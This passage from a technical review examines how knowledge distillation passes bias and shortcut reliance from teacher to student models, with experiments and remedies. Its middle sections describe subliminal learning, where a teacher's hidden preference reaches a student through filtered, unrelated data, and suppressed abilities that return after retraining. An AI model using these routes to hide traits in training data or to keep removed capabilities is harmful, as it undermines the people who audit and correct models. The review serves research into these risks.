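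Distillation did no such harm on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small images with 10 and 100 equally common classes, where it raised accuracy on the worst class by 0.9 and 3.3 points respectively. The researchers then removed images from CIFAR-100 until its most common class had 100 times as many as its rarest. On this version, distillation raised average accuracy from 43.2% to 45.4% but lowered accuracy on the ten worst classes from 2.3% to 0.9%. When they removed images from CIFAR-10 in the same way, distillation raised accuracy on the worst class by 4.4 points. Distillation therefore doesn't have to harm a rare class, as long as the model can learn it from the few examples available.

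The researchers trace the harm to the teacher's confident mistakes. They sorted the classes of the thinned CIFAR-100 into ten buckets by the teacher's accuracy and computed its average margin in each. The margin is the probability the teacher gives the correct class minus the highest probability it gives any other class. The average margin was negative in five buckets, and in those the student was generally less accurate than the teacher. This is evidence that the student amplified the teacher's mistakes, since a student that only inherited them would be about as accurate as its teacher.

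Accuracy on the ten worst classes fell from 3.0% with hard labels to 0.9% after one round of distillation and zero after two, while average accuracy stayed between 44% and 46%.

A small calculation shows how errors can compound like this. Suppose a model estimates one number b_g for each group, the true value is 1 in every group, and a penalty of strength λ pulls the estimates towards zero. Minimizing Σ (target − b_g)² + λ · b_g² over the n_g examples in a group gives

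b_g = n_g / (n_g + λ) · (average target)

With λ = 50, a teacher trained on the true values estimates 0.99 for a group of 3,498 and 0.53 for a group of 56. A student with the same penalty, trained on the teacher's estimates, gets 0.97 and 0.28. The student would have matched the teacher if it had been trained on the true values, so distillation lowers the large group's estimate by 0.02 and the small group's by 0.25, which is nearly half.

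Separately from this illustration, Lukasik and colleagues (2022) prove in the journal version of the paper that distillation can harm underrepresented subgroups "in certain regression settings". The proof shows that the harm is possible, but not that it is common.

### A forest teaches a single tree

One experiment by Lukasik and colleagues uses a student that is closer to interpretable. The task is to predict whether someone earns at least $50,000, using census data on about 48,000 people. The teacher is a random forest of 500 decision trees, and the student is a single tree with up to 20 levels. The student learns from both the teacher's scores, with a weight of 0.9, and the true labels, with a weight of 0.1.

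Distillation raised the tree's balanced accuracy from 76.2% to 79.3%. The changes in each subgroup, in percentage points, were much less even:

| Subgroup | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| High-income men | +8.4 |
| Low-income men | −2.2 |
| High-income women | +2.4 |
| Low-income women | +0.4 |
| High-income Asian or Pacific Islander men | +19.6 |
| Low-income Asian or Pacific Islander men | −5.9 |
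| High-income Black women | −2.4 |

For men, both changes mean that the distilled tree predicts a high income more often, which makes it more accurate for men who have one and less accurate for men who don't. The paper's main table lists the −5.9 and −2.4 as results for all Asian men and all Black women, but the appendix shows that each covers only one income class. Some subgroups are also tiny, so the 66.7-point drop in accuracy for high-income American Indian women could come from two people out of three.

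The experiment shows that a tree can lose accuracy on some groups while its average improves. It doesn't show that the tree inherited these losses from the forest, because the researchers compare the tree with one trained on hard labels and don't report the forest's accuracy for each subgroup. A tree with 20 levels can also have too many branches for anyone to read as a whole, although each prediction depends on at most 20 conditions.

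None of these experiments involves a known shortcut. Waterbirds is likely similar, though, because its bias-conflicting images are also rare and a biased teacher may also misclassify them with high confidence.

### When the student is stronger than its teacher

A student doesn't always do worse than a biased teacher. In weak-to-strong generalization, a strong pretrained model learns from the answers of a weaker one and often outperforms it. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studies when this still works with skewed data.

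Their theory has two groups, a majority and a minority, and three minority shares: η_ℓ in the teacher's labelled data, η_u in the transfer set, and η_t in the test data. M measures how far apart the two groups lie in the teacher's features, relative to the spread within each group. The part of the teacher's error that comes from the imbalance is proportional to

(η_t − η_ℓ)² · M

If the student encodes the groups in a way unrelated to the teacher's, and the transfer set is large, the corresponding part of its own error is proportional to

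(η_u − η_ℓ)² · M

The test share η_t has dropped out of the formula. What matters for the student is whether its transfer set has the same mix of groups as the teacher's training data. These are the values for a balanced test set, as multiples of M:

| Minority share in teacher's data | Minority share in transfer set | Teacher's error from imbalance | Student's error from imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|
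| 5% | 5% | 0.20 | 0 |
| 5% | 50% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 5% | 0 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |

The second row is surprising because balancing the transfer set removes the student's advantage over a biased teacher. The teacher's answers are most reliable on the mix of groups it trained on. If the student can't represent the groups as the teacher does, it learns the teacher's average behaviour over the transfer set, which is most accurate when the set has that same mix. In the third row, a student of a balanced teacher picks up an error from the transfer set alone.

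The student also averages out some of the noise in the teacher's labels, so it can still outperform its teacher when the two shares differ. But this gain is limited. With shares of 40% and 10%, for example, the student does worse than its teacher if the groups are far enough apart, even with unlimited transfer data.

Liu and colleagues tested these predictions with five pretrained vision models, paired as teachers and students. They froze the models' features and trained only the final classifiers. Besides Waterbirds, they used one dataset in which gender is a shortcut for age and two in which the background is a shortcut for the object. Students of a teacher trained on balanced data improved as the minority share of the transfer set rose. Students of a teacher trained on the original skewed data outperformed it when the transfer set was equally skewed, but their advantage shrank as the transfer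 set became more balanced. The teacher stayed the same in each comparison, so the smaller advantage means the students became less accurate.

Their remedy needs no group labels. After the usual training, they keep the transfer images on which the student is most confident and train it again on the teacher's labels for those images. The loss on each image is

(1 − p^q) / q

where p is the probability the student gives to the teacher's label and q is between 0 and 1. As q approaches zero, this becomes ordinary cross-entropy. A larger q limits the penalty for rejecting a label. If p is 0.01, cross-entropy is 4.6, but with q = 0.7 the loss is only 1.4, so a wrong label from the teacher has less influence.

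Average accuracy improved in 67 of 70 combinations of dataset, model pair and type of skew. The relative improvement in worst-group accuracy averaged 21.1% on Waterbirds and between 3.8% and 7.7% on the two other datasets with a clear worst group. With a biased teacher and a balanced transfer set, choosing images the teacher classified confidently mattered more than the new loss. On Waterbirds, using all images lowered worst-group accuracy by 8.6 points, while returning to cross-entropy lowered it by 2.4. The selection tends to drop minority images, which brings the transfer set closer to the teacher's skewed data. This helps because of the teacher's particular weakness, so it doesn't justify discarding rare examples in general.

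### What changes when the student is the less capable model

The theory assumes that both models can represent the correct answer perfectly and that the student represents the groups at least as efficiently as the teacher. A student that is a short formula over a few concepts may not meet either condition. If the concepts can't distinguish two classes, no transfer set can remove the resulting error, and the theory does not account for this error.

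The student's advantage also depends on encoding the groups differently from the teacher. The full formula for its error from imbalance is proportional to

‖(η_u − η_ℓ) · μ_T + (η_t − η_u) · Ξμ_S‖²

μ_T and μ_S are the differences between the groups in the teacher's and the student's features, and Ξ measures how similar the two encodings are. Ξ is zero when the encodings are unrelated, which leaves only the first part of the expression. If the encodings are identical, Ξμ_S equals μ_T and the expression becomes (η_t − η_ℓ)² · ‖μ_T‖², which equals the teacher's error whatever the transfer set contains. A concept-based student that reads its concepts from the teacher's features may be close to this case, but this is an inference from the formula that Liu and colleagues did not test.

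The formula also suggests that a readable student whose concepts describe only the bird, with no leaked information about the background, can't copy the teacher's dependence on the background and might average it out. The student would still need enough concepts to recognise the birds.

The theory also doesn't cover a typical biased teacher, which keeps relying on the shortcut however much skewed data it is trained on. In the theory, all of the teacher's error comes from noisy labels in a limited training set, so the error disappears as the set grows.

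### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student might also inherit something that the transfer data don't visibly contain. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) describes how Cloud and colleagues first demonstrated this effect, which they called subliminal learning. They gave a language model a preference for a particular animal, had it generate unrelated data such as sequences of numbers, and removed any reference to the animal. A second model trained on the remaining data acquired the same preference.

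The effect also occurs in small image classifiers. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes an experiment in which Cloud and colleagues trained a teacher to recognise handwritten digits and gave it three extra outputs with no role in the task. A student trained to match only those three outputs recognised over 50% of test digits, compared with 10% for guessing. According to *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026), the student was trained without the digit images, their labels or the teacher's scores for the ten digits.

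The student in that experiment starts from the same weights as the teacher, and a simple approximation shows why this matters. Let Δ be the small change that training made to the teacher's weights, and let J be the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. On any input, the teacher's outputs differ from the untrained student's by about JΔ. A gradient step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights in the direction JᵀJΔ, and

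Δᵀ(JᵀJΔ) = ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

So the step never points away from the teacher's change, even if the input is unrelated to the task. If the two models start from different weights, the same change Δ can have a different effect in the student, and the argument fails.

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between independently initialized models, and *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that a shared starting point is required. Tang and colleagues' experiments from October 2026 contradict this. They trained students on numbers from teachers with an animal preference and counted the runs in which the student's probability for that animal exceeded the highest value in any control run:

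| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

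The first four rows are for Pythia, a family of small language models. Transfer between different models occurs but is usually much weaker. The medians exclude runs that didn't beat the controls. The strongest cross-model results with Pythia often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability.

Part of the signal was how often the teacher used each number. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that matched only these frequencies. The random numbers still produced 40% to 92% of the original effect in Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in another model family. A student can learn a pattern like this even if it shares no weights with the teacher.

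When students learned from the teacher's probabilities for the next word instead, a preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. The training text never mentioned bears, but the teacher's probabilities favoured animal words. In one set of runs, the researchers removed animal names from the loss, and the effect almost disappeared between two Pythia models of different sizes. Much of the transfer between different models may therefore be ordinary imitation of the teacher's probabilities.

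They also found that equally biased teachers can pass on different amounts of bias. When the statements about bears came at the start of the teacher's training documents instead of the end, the teacher was about as biased, but its students acquired much less of the preference. Measuring a teacher's bias is therefore not enough to predict how biased its students will be.

### Abilities that stay behind

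*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote et al., 2025) reports a result that seems to point the other way. Unlearning means training a model to lose an unwanted ability, but the ability often returns after a little further training. The researchers trained a small language model on equal amounts of English and Korean text, then suppressed its Korean with three unlearning methods. In a parallel experiment, they suppressed multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. They then distilled each suppressed model into a new one with the same architecture and random initial weights.

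The study tested whether an ability was really gone by training the models on it again and measuring how fast it came back. The distilled students relearned far more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never seen the unwanted data. Students were less resistant to relearning when the ability had been poorly suppressed in the teacher. This happened with one method that left the teacher with only 62% accuracy on the arithmetic it was supposed to keep and 6.8% on the arithmetic it was supposed to lose, compared with 80% and 1.3% for the best method.

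Another comparison isolates the effect of the starting weights. Lee and colleagues trained two students to match the outputs of a teacher that had never learned the unwanted ability. One student started from random weights and the other from a model that already had the ability. Both matched the teacher almost perfectly, but the second relearned the ability much faster because its weights still held most of what the ability required, even though its outputs had changed.

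The two lines of work are compatible because one concerns an active preference and the other a suppressed ability. A teacher's preference for an animal changes the probabilities or numbers it produces, so the student can learn the preference from them. A well-suppressed ability barely affects the teacher's outputs, so the student inherits it mainly through shared weights.

Neither study used an interpretable student or tested a shortcut in images, so applying their results here is an inference. A decision tree trained on the teacher's answers shares no weights with it, so the argument about aligned gradient steps doesn't apply. But if the teacher's probabilities still vary with the background, the tree can learn that pattern whenever one of its inputs does too.

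If the teacher's shortcut is fully suppressed, a tree trained only on its outputs should not learn the shortcut, provided that the transfer set doesn't reintroduce it. Lee and colleagues' result supports this only indirectly, because their students had the same architecture as their teachers. A student that builds its concepts on the teacher's frozen features is more like the model that started with the unwanted ability. Even if its answers are free of the shortcut at first, refitting its final rules on skewed data could quickly bring the shortcut back.

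## Why can a debiased teacher still produce a biased student?

Even if the teacher ignores the background, its student can learn a background shortcut from the transfer set, because the student is trained on the teacher's answers only for those images.

### Two rules with almost the same loss

Suppose a perfect teacher is almost certain of every answer, the two kinds of bird are equally common, and the background matches the bird in 95% of the transfer images. A student that gives each kind a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of 0.69. If it learns only the background, and gives the matching bird a probability of 0.95, its loss falls by 71% to 0.20. Only the remaining 0.20 can push it to learn about the birds themselves, and a large network can remove much of that too by memorising the images where the bird and background don't match.

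If the transfer set has no bias-conflicting images, both rules match the teacher perfectly, so the loss does not favor the right one. Popp, Laube and colleagues (2025) tested this case in *Improving Knowledge Distillation Under Unknown Covariate Shift Through Confidence-Guided Data Augmentation*. Their teacher was CLIP, a large model pretrained on captioned images, and their student was a small vision transformer that learned only from CLIP's soft labels. From a dataset similar to Waterbirds, they kept 250 waterbirds on water and 250 landbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy was 93.8% for the teacher and 13.0% for the student.

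They also distilled a gender classifier on photographs of young blond women and older men who weren't blond. Worst-group accuracy was 91.9% for the teacher and 53.4% for the student. Ordinary training on the hard labels gave 57.8%, so the teacher's probabilities apparently didn't help that group. Of the test images on which student and teacher disagreed, 94% of the birds and 96% of the faces came from groups missing from the transfer set.

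Chormai, Müller and Montavon (2026), in *Investigating the Robustness of Subtask Distillation under Spurious Correlation*, varied the strength of the shortcut. Their teachers were standard ImageNet networks, and the task was to tell apart five wading birds, such as flamingos and spoonbills. They pasted a handwritten digit into the corner of some images. In the transfer set the digit indicated the species, and in the test set it was random. The table gives the test accuracy of students trained only on the teacher's outputs, by the share of images with a digit:

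| Teacher and student | Teacher | No digits | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 and a smaller ResNet-18 | 97–98% | 90.8% | 83.9% | 45.6% |
| WideResNet-101 and MobileNetV4 | 98% | 90.0% | 62.7% | 32.0% |
| ViT-B/16 and EfficientFormerV2 | 99.6% | 91.9% | 72.7% | 24.0% |

Guessing gives 20%. If anything, the students' figures overstate their performance, because the researchers chose the training settings using validation images with random digits. Replacing or blanking out parts of an image showed that the output-only student relied mainly on the digit. The digits had little effect on the teachers and the loss contained no hard labels, so the bias must have come from the transfer set.

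Which matching rule a network learns depends partly on which is easier to learn. Wu, Lubana and colleagues, in *What Mechanisms Does Knowledge Distillation Distill?*, built images with three cues to the class: a photograph of an object, a picture of clothing, and a box of random pixels whose position indicated the class. They trained teachers and students of the same architecture on all 49 pairings of cue sets, again with soft labels only. When the box was available to both models, both learned to use it and ignored the pictures. If the teacher used the box, and the clothing and the box indicated the same class in the transfer set, the student could learn to classify by clothing even though its teacher had not.

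A student may also rely on the background because it recognises birds poorly. Suppose its bird concepts alone recover a perfect teacher's answer 90% of the time, with errors that don't depend on the background, and the background matches that answer on 95% of the transfer set. The bird concepts then contribute log-odds of ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.2, and the background contributes ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.9. The student with the lowest loss adds the two, so its prediction follows the background whenever they conflict. It matches the teacher on 95% of the transfer set but fails on every bias-conflicting image. A larger transfer set with the same skew wouldn't help, but on a balanced set the background would contribute nothing and the student would score 90% in every group.

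If the bird concepts were 97% reliable, they would contribute 3.5 to the log-odds and outweigh the background when the two conflict. But the student would give a duck in a forest a waterbird probability of only 0.63, so it could still misclassify the duck if it were slightly obscured.

### Lee and Lee's experiments

In 2023, Lee and Lee were, as far as they knew, the first to study distillation on data with a shortcut. They distilled a ResNet-50 into the smaller ResNet-18 for images, and the language model BERT into the smaller DistilBERT for text. They debiased the teachers with group DRO and used the skewed training sets as transfer sets. Along with Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI, they used CivilComments, a set of online comments in which any mention of a demographic group is a shortcut for "toxic".

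The table gives worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets. The figures for students are averages over three runs.

| Model | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 90.8% (91.9%) | 90.7% (92.9%) | 78.9% (85.0%) | 78.8% (80.3%) |
| Student, hard labels only | 33.8% (75.0%) | 44.1% (95.9%) | 57.5% (91.0%) | 14.1% (50.7%) |
| Student, half hard labels (α = 0.5) | 67.9% (87.9%) | 62.0% (95.6%) | 69.1% (87.5%) | 46.2% (57.5%) |
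| Student, teacher only (α = 1) | 84.9% (88.6%) | 84.4% (93.7%) | 74.0% (85.0%) | 51.0% (57.3%) |
| Student-sized model, group DRO | 81.1% (87.0%) | 86.4% (93.0%) | 77.3% (82.2%) | 47.5% (50.7%) |

When hard labels had half the weight in the loss, the student did worse than a model of the same size debiased directly with group DRO, though only by about a point on MultiNLI. When it learned from the teacher alone, the student did better than that model on Waterbirds and MultiNLI and worse on the other two datasets. The claim that a debiased teacher produces a biased student is therefore much better supported for the mixed loss than for distillation in general.

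### How much of the failure comes from hard labels?

On Waterbirds, the student trained with the mixed loss fell 22.9 points short of its teacher in the worst group. Removing the hard labels recovered 17.0 of those points, or 74%. It recovered 78% of the shortfall on CelebA, 50% on CivilComments and 15% on MultiNLI. So hard labels caused about three-quarters of the shortfall on the two image datasets. The CivilComments figure is uncertain because the mixed-loss result has a reported spread of ±6.5 points.

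Hard labels do a lot of harm even though a good teacher gives the same answers on most training images. One likely reason is that the loss on hard labels always falls as the student becomes more confident in the labeled class. Suppose a student's log-odds for the correct class are 4 + s when the background matches the bird and 4 − s when it doesn't, and a penalty on large weights keeps the bird's contribution at 4. If the teacher gives 4 on every image, the student matches its soft labels exactly at s = 0 and gains nothing by using the background. On hard labels, with 95% of backgrounds matching, the average loss is lowest at s = 1.5, because using the background makes the student more confident on most images.

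Results with a different teacher provide some support for this explanation. Lee and Lee also debiased a ResNet-50 with Just Train Twice (JTT), which trains a network normally and then retrains it with extra weight on the examples it got wrong. This teacher fitted every Waterbirds training image, so its top answers on the transfer set matched the hard labels. When a student was trained on this teacher's outputs alone, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.0% to 73.6%, a loss of 12.4 points, about twice the 5.9 points lost with the group DRO teacher. Dropping the hard labels may protect a student less if the teacher's outputs closely resemble them.

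The nominal half-and-half weighting could also be misleading, because Lee and Lee's formula doesn't show the usual factor of τ² on the soft part of the loss. If they also left it out in training, the hard labels dominated the mixed loss.

The remaining 5.9 points on Waterbirds aren't necessarily due to bias. Average accuracy also fell, by 3.3 points, and a small network may be worse at recognising birds in general.

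### The fall on MultiNLI is mostly a general loss of accuracy

Lee and Lee highlight the fall in worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI, from 78.8% for the teacher to 46.2% for the student with the mixed loss. Average accuracy also fell, from 80.3% to 57.5%, which matches 22.8 of the 32.6 points lost in the worst group. Only the other 9.8 points, which widened the gap between average and worst-group accuracy from 1.5 to 11.3 points, look like added bias.

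MultiNLI has three possible answers, so guessing gives about 33% accuracy. Even DistilBERT trained on the hard labels averaged only 50.7%. The model is large enough for the task, since a student with the same architecture averaged 74.8% when it copied the teacher's features. The ordinary students were probably badly trained, so their MultiNLI results are weak evidence about how distillation affects bias.

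The image students raise another question, because Lee and Lee had modified them. Their own method needs an extra block of three convolutional layers, a projector, to convert the student's features to the size of the teacher's. They added the projector to the other image students as well, so that all of them had a similar number of parameters. An appendix gives worst-group accuracy without it:

| Image student | Waterbirds, with | Waterbirds, without | CelebA, with | CelebA, without |
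|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels only | 33.8% | 18.6% | 44.1% | 45.6% |
| JTT, no teacher | 80.5% | 81.8% | 77.8% | 78.3% |
| Group DRO, no teacher | 81.1% | 80.0% | 86.4% | 87.6% |
| Teacher only (α = 1) | 84.9% | 84.7% | 84.4% | 84.7% |

Removing the projector made almost no difference to the student trained on the teacher alone, but it lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 15 points under ordinary training. The appendix doesn't report this comparison for the mixed loss. Since half of that loss is ordinary training, the 67.9% on Waterbirds could depend on the projector, and so could the estimate that hard labels caused 74% of the shortfall there.

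### Copying the last layer and upweighting the exceptions

Lee and Lee's remedy, DeTT, replaces the student's last layer with the teacher's and keeps it fixed. The rest of the student learns to reproduce the features that enter that layer, by minimizing

‖φ_S(x) − φ_T(x)‖²

where φ_S(x) and φ_T(x) are the student's and teacher's features for an image x. DeTT gives extra weight to images that a separate, ordinarily trained network misclassifies, because many of them are bias-conflicting. It uses the hard labels only to find these images. A smaller set with background labels is still necessary for choosing the weight.

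An ablation compares the two parts of the remedy, with these worst-group accuracies:

| Student | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's outputs | 84.9% | 84.4% |
| Teacher's outputs, with upweighting | 86.3% | 89.1% |
| Copied last layer | 71.4% | 89.0% |
| Copied last layer, with upweighting (DeTT) | 87.5% | 89.5% |

On Waterbirds, copying the last layer without upweighting was 13.5 points worse than matching the outputs. With upweighting, copying the layer was 1.2 points better on Waterbirds and 0.4 better on CelebA, which is within the variation between runs. The upweighting therefore matters more than the copied layer on Waterbirds, and on CelebA either one alone does nearly as well as both. On MultiNLI, DeTT reached 70.2% in the worst group, but the experiment didn't include upweighting with the teacher's outputs there.

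The weight needs tuning. On Waterbirds, DeTT scored 76.6% with a weight of 5, 84.7% with 20 and 87.5% with 50. On CelebA, weights of 5 and 20 did slightly worse than no upweighting.

Upweighting works directly against the mechanism, because it makes the background a poorer guide to the teacher's answers. From the effective group sizes that Lee and Lee report, a background-only rule would be right on about 61% of the weighted Waterbirds data, down from 95.0%. (Those sizes can't come from their stated weight of 50, since the group of 56 images grows to 4,656. They fit a weight of 100. With 50, the rule would be right on about 66%.)

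A later paper, *Using Early Readouts to Mediate Featural Bias in Distillation* (2023), describes a method that beat DeTT on worst-group accuracy and in nearly all bias-conflicting groups.

### ImageNet as the transfer set

DeTT's feature matching needs no labels, so Lee and Lee could also use ImageNet as the transfer set. They copied the last layer and used no upweighting. This is their paper's most direct test of whether the transfer set causes the bias.

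The results by group also confirm that the paper's bird labels are swapped. Weighted by the sizes of the test groups, the accuracies for the student trained on hard labels average 75.0%, as the paper reports, only after the two labels are exchanged. With the labels as printed, the average would be 67.2%. These are the accuracies with the labels corrected:

| Group | Teacher | Copied layer, Waterbirds as transfer set | Copied layer, ImageNet as transfer set |
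|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 93.4% | 89.4% | 85.0% |
| Landbirds on water | 90.8% | 71.4% | 82.1% |
| Waterbirds on land | 91.0% | 84.6% | 90.4% |
| Waterbirds on water | 91.7% | 92.1% | 91.1% |

With Waterbirds as the transfer set, the student's accuracy differed between backgrounds by 18.0 points for landbirds and 7.5 for waterbirds. With ImageNet, the differences were 2.9 and 0.7, almost the same as the teacher's 2.6 and 0.7. The ImageNet student was worse at recognising landbirds, but about equally so on land and on water. This is good evidence that the skewed transfer set caused the dependence on the background, although ImageNet is also far larger, which may have helped.

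The result didn't carry over to CelebA. Accuracy on blond men, the worst group, was 89.0% with CelebA as the transfer set and 80.6% with ImageNet. The accuracy gap between blond women and blond men grew from 3.2 to 9.5 points. ImageNet isn't a collection of faces, so matching the teacher's features on it may reveal little about how the teacher handles hair colour and gender.

### Debiasing methods, model sizes and the value of a teacher

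Cheng and colleagues tested far more models in 2025, with five sizes each of two language models (BERT and T5) and two image networks (ResNet and the vision transformer ViT). The BERT models range from 2 to 24 layers. They used the image datasets CelebA and Waterbirds and the text datasets MultiNLI and QQP. QQP consists of question pairs, and a model can use shared words as a shortcut for judging that two questions have the same meaning.

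The experiments covered ordinary training and eight debiasing methods. Several of the text methods train a deliberately biased model alongside the main one, so that the main model focuses on examples where the shortcut fails. The image methods included last-layer retraining.

For each method, they trained a teacher, a student of that teacher, and a model of the student's size with no teacher. They measured in-distribution accuracy on the usual test set and out-of-distribution accuracy on examples where the shortcut fails. For images, out-of-distribution accuracy is the accuracy of the worst group. The spurious gap is in-distribution accuracy minus out-of-distribution accuracy.

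The students' extra bias depended partly on the difference in size between student and teacher. Students agreed with their teachers more when the two were close in size. With the smallest student and ordinary training, moving from a medium teacher to the next size up raised the spurious gap from 6.5 to 8.1 points. Cheng and colleagues described the result more positively in an earlier abstract of their study, writing that distillation transfers debiasing effectively between models of similar size.

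Comparing a student with a larger teacher mixes the effect of distillation with the effect of size. A better baseline is a model of the same size as the student, trained without a teacher. Distillation achieved very little compared with that baseline. On text, it changed out-of-distribution performance by no more than about one point in either direction but improved in-distribution performance, so the gap between the two tended to widen.

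The image results were worse. Cheng and colleagues report averages for 15 combinations of teacher and student size. In 13 of them, the distilled student had lower worst-group accuracy than the model trained without a teacher. The mean drop across all 15 was about 2 points, and the largest was 7.5 points, for the smallest student with the second-largest teacher.

A much smaller student may be unable to learn everything its teacher has learned, and the debiasing and distillation objectives may interfere with each other. Distilled models have also been found to be more confident, which could hurt their performance on examples where the shortcut is wrong.

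*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2026) gives a more precise account of the size problem. Lee and Chung trained students to resist small, deliberate changes to an image. They found 5,217 training images that ResNet-18 never learned in 60 runs, compared with 1,559 for a much larger network. In their theoretical model, some images contain a feature that the teacher can use but the student can't represent. The student fits those images using irrelevant noise if the teacher is confident about them, but not if the teacher is uncertain. With a skewed transfer set, the student could use the background instead of the noise, though Lee and Chung didn't test shortcuts.

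### What the internal analysis shows

Cheng and colleagues also compared the models layer by layer, using a measure of how similarly two networks represent the same inputs. The student's layers resembled the teacher's corresponding layers on in-distribution examples, but the resemblance was weaker in the middle and later layers on out-of-distribution examples. This fits the mechanism, since the student had few chances to learn what the teacher does when the shortcut fails.

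They then estimated how much each part of a language model contributed to its final answer. Attention heads, which combine information from different words, had a moderately positive effect in teachers and a negative effect in distilled students. But the heads also had a negative effect in models trained without a teacher, which were less biased than the distilled ones, so the negative effect alone can't explain the students' extra bias. The analysis compares finished models, so it doesn't establish which internal differences cause the bias.

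### Three remedies and a column that doesn't add up

Cheng and colleagues tried three ways to improve the transfer:

- They used better data, which meant filtered, generated examples for text and equally large groups for images.
- They distilled in steps, from each model size to the next one down.
- They started the student from the teacher's weights, or from the teacher's first few layers if the student was smaller.

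The table gives the average difference between teacher and student, in points. If the spurious gap is in-distribution minus out-of-distribution performance, the difference in the gap should be the first column minus the second. The last column gives the size of that difference, which is how much larger the student's gap is than the teacher's.

| Distillation | In distribution | Out of distribution | Gap, as reported | Gap, by the definition |
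|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.1 | 7.3 | 12.7 | 2.2 |
| Better data | 2.3 | 5.4 | 8.2 | 3.1 |
| In steps | 3.6 | 5.9 | 9.9 | 2.3 |
| Teacher's weights | 4.7 | 6.5 | 11.5 | 1.8 |

The reported gaps don't match the definition, and averaging absolute differences wouldn't explain them either. For standard distillation, the paper reports 12.7, but the average absolute difference in the gap can't exceed the sum of the other two averages, which is 12.4.

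This affects the ranking of the remedies. In the reported column, better data reduces the gap most. Under the definition, better data widens the student's extra gap, because it improves in-distribution performance more than out-of-distribution performance. The out-of-distribution column is easier to interpret, and all three remedies help there. Better data reduces the student's shortfall by 1.9 points, distillation in steps by 1.4, and the teacher's weights by 0.8.

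The gain from better data doesn't isolate the transfer set, because Cheng and colleagues used that data to train the teachers too.

### Do the two studies disagree?

On Waterbirds, Lee and Lee's student learned from the teacher alone and beat a directly debiased model of the same size by 3.8 points in worst-group accuracy. But Cheng and colleagues found that distillation lowered worst-group accuracy by 3.3 points on average with the same pair of model sizes, ResNet-50 and ResNet-18.

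The experiments differ in ways that could explain this. Cheng and colleagues combined distillation with debiasing objectives, most of which use the hard labels, whereas Lee and Lee's best ordinary student never used those labels. Their average also covers both image datasets and both types of image network. Lee and Lee's teacher-only student did 2.0 points worse than the directly debiased model on CelebA, so their two image results also conflict with each other.

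It seems that a debiased teacher can help a small neural student, but that the benefit is modest and easy to lose. It is most likely when the loss leaves out the hard labels, the teacher hasn't memorised the transfer set, and the two models are close in size. Lee and Lee tested only one pair of model sizes for images and one for text, so their results provide no evidence on whether closeness in size matters.

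### What this means for an interpretable student

Neither study used an interpretable student, so what follows is inference. The student's number of parameters probably matters less than whether it can reproduce the teacher's answers from its concepts. A short rule has far less capacity than the smallest BERT, which suggests a serious size gap, but a student with accurate bird concepts may need only a few of them.

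Suppose a decision tree is trained to copy a perfect teacher, and its best single bird concept matches the teacher's answer 80% of the time in every group. On the original Waterbirds training set, the background matches 95.0% of the answers, so a tree that splits first on the most accurate feature would split on the background. On the upweighted data, the background matches only 61% to 66%, so the tree would split on the bird concept instead. Upweighting works for any student trained with a weighted loss, including trees, linear models and Ghosh and colleagues' experts. Copying the teacher's last layer is harder to apply to these students because that layer takes in hundreds of unnamed features.

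Ghosh and colleagues gave hard labels very little weight in the settings they report, so their students are closer to Lee and Lee's teacher-only version than to the mixed one. This removes one source of bias, but the transfer set is still skewed.

Dependence on the background is easier to detect in an interpretable student than in a large neural one. A large neural student can use the background for most images and memorise the exceptions, so its fidelity looks excellent on the whole transfer set. A rule with a handful of concepts can't memorise 240 separate images. If it depends on the background, it will disagree with a good teacher on many of the bias-conflicting images it trained on, and checking fidelity by group will reveal the problem before the student is used on new data.

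## What changes to the distillation protect the student?

Lee and Lee protected their student mainly by giving extra weight to images that an ordinary network gets wrong. Other methods choose the weights differently, or change the teachers, what the student has to match, or the images themselves. These differences matter most when the transfer set contains no bias-conflicting images. Reweighting then has no such images to emphasize, but changing the target or the images can still give the student information that the shortcut doesn't provide. All the experiments here use neural students.

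### Giving the exceptions more weight

Networks often pick up a shortcut in their early layers, because a patch of blue is easier to detect than a species of bird. *Using Early Readouts to Mediate Featural Bias in Distillation* turns this into a way of finding exceptions. Its method, DEDIER, attaches a small classifier to an early layer of the student and retrains it after every pass through the data. When this classifier gets an image right, the image keeps a weight of 1 in the distillation loss. When it gets the image wrong, the weight is

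w = exp(β · m^α)

Here m is the classifier's margin, its highest class probability minus its second highest, and α and β are settings the researchers tune. With β = 4 and α = 1, an image that the classifier gets wrong has a weight of 37 if the margin is 0.9 and 2.2 if the margin is 0.2.

The margin matters because errors alone don't reliably identify worst-group images. After one training pass through Waterbirds, early layers misclassified nearly every image in the worst group, but only about 10% to 20% of the images they misclassified belonged to that group. The errors on worst-group images were more confident than the other errors, so the formula gives them more weight.

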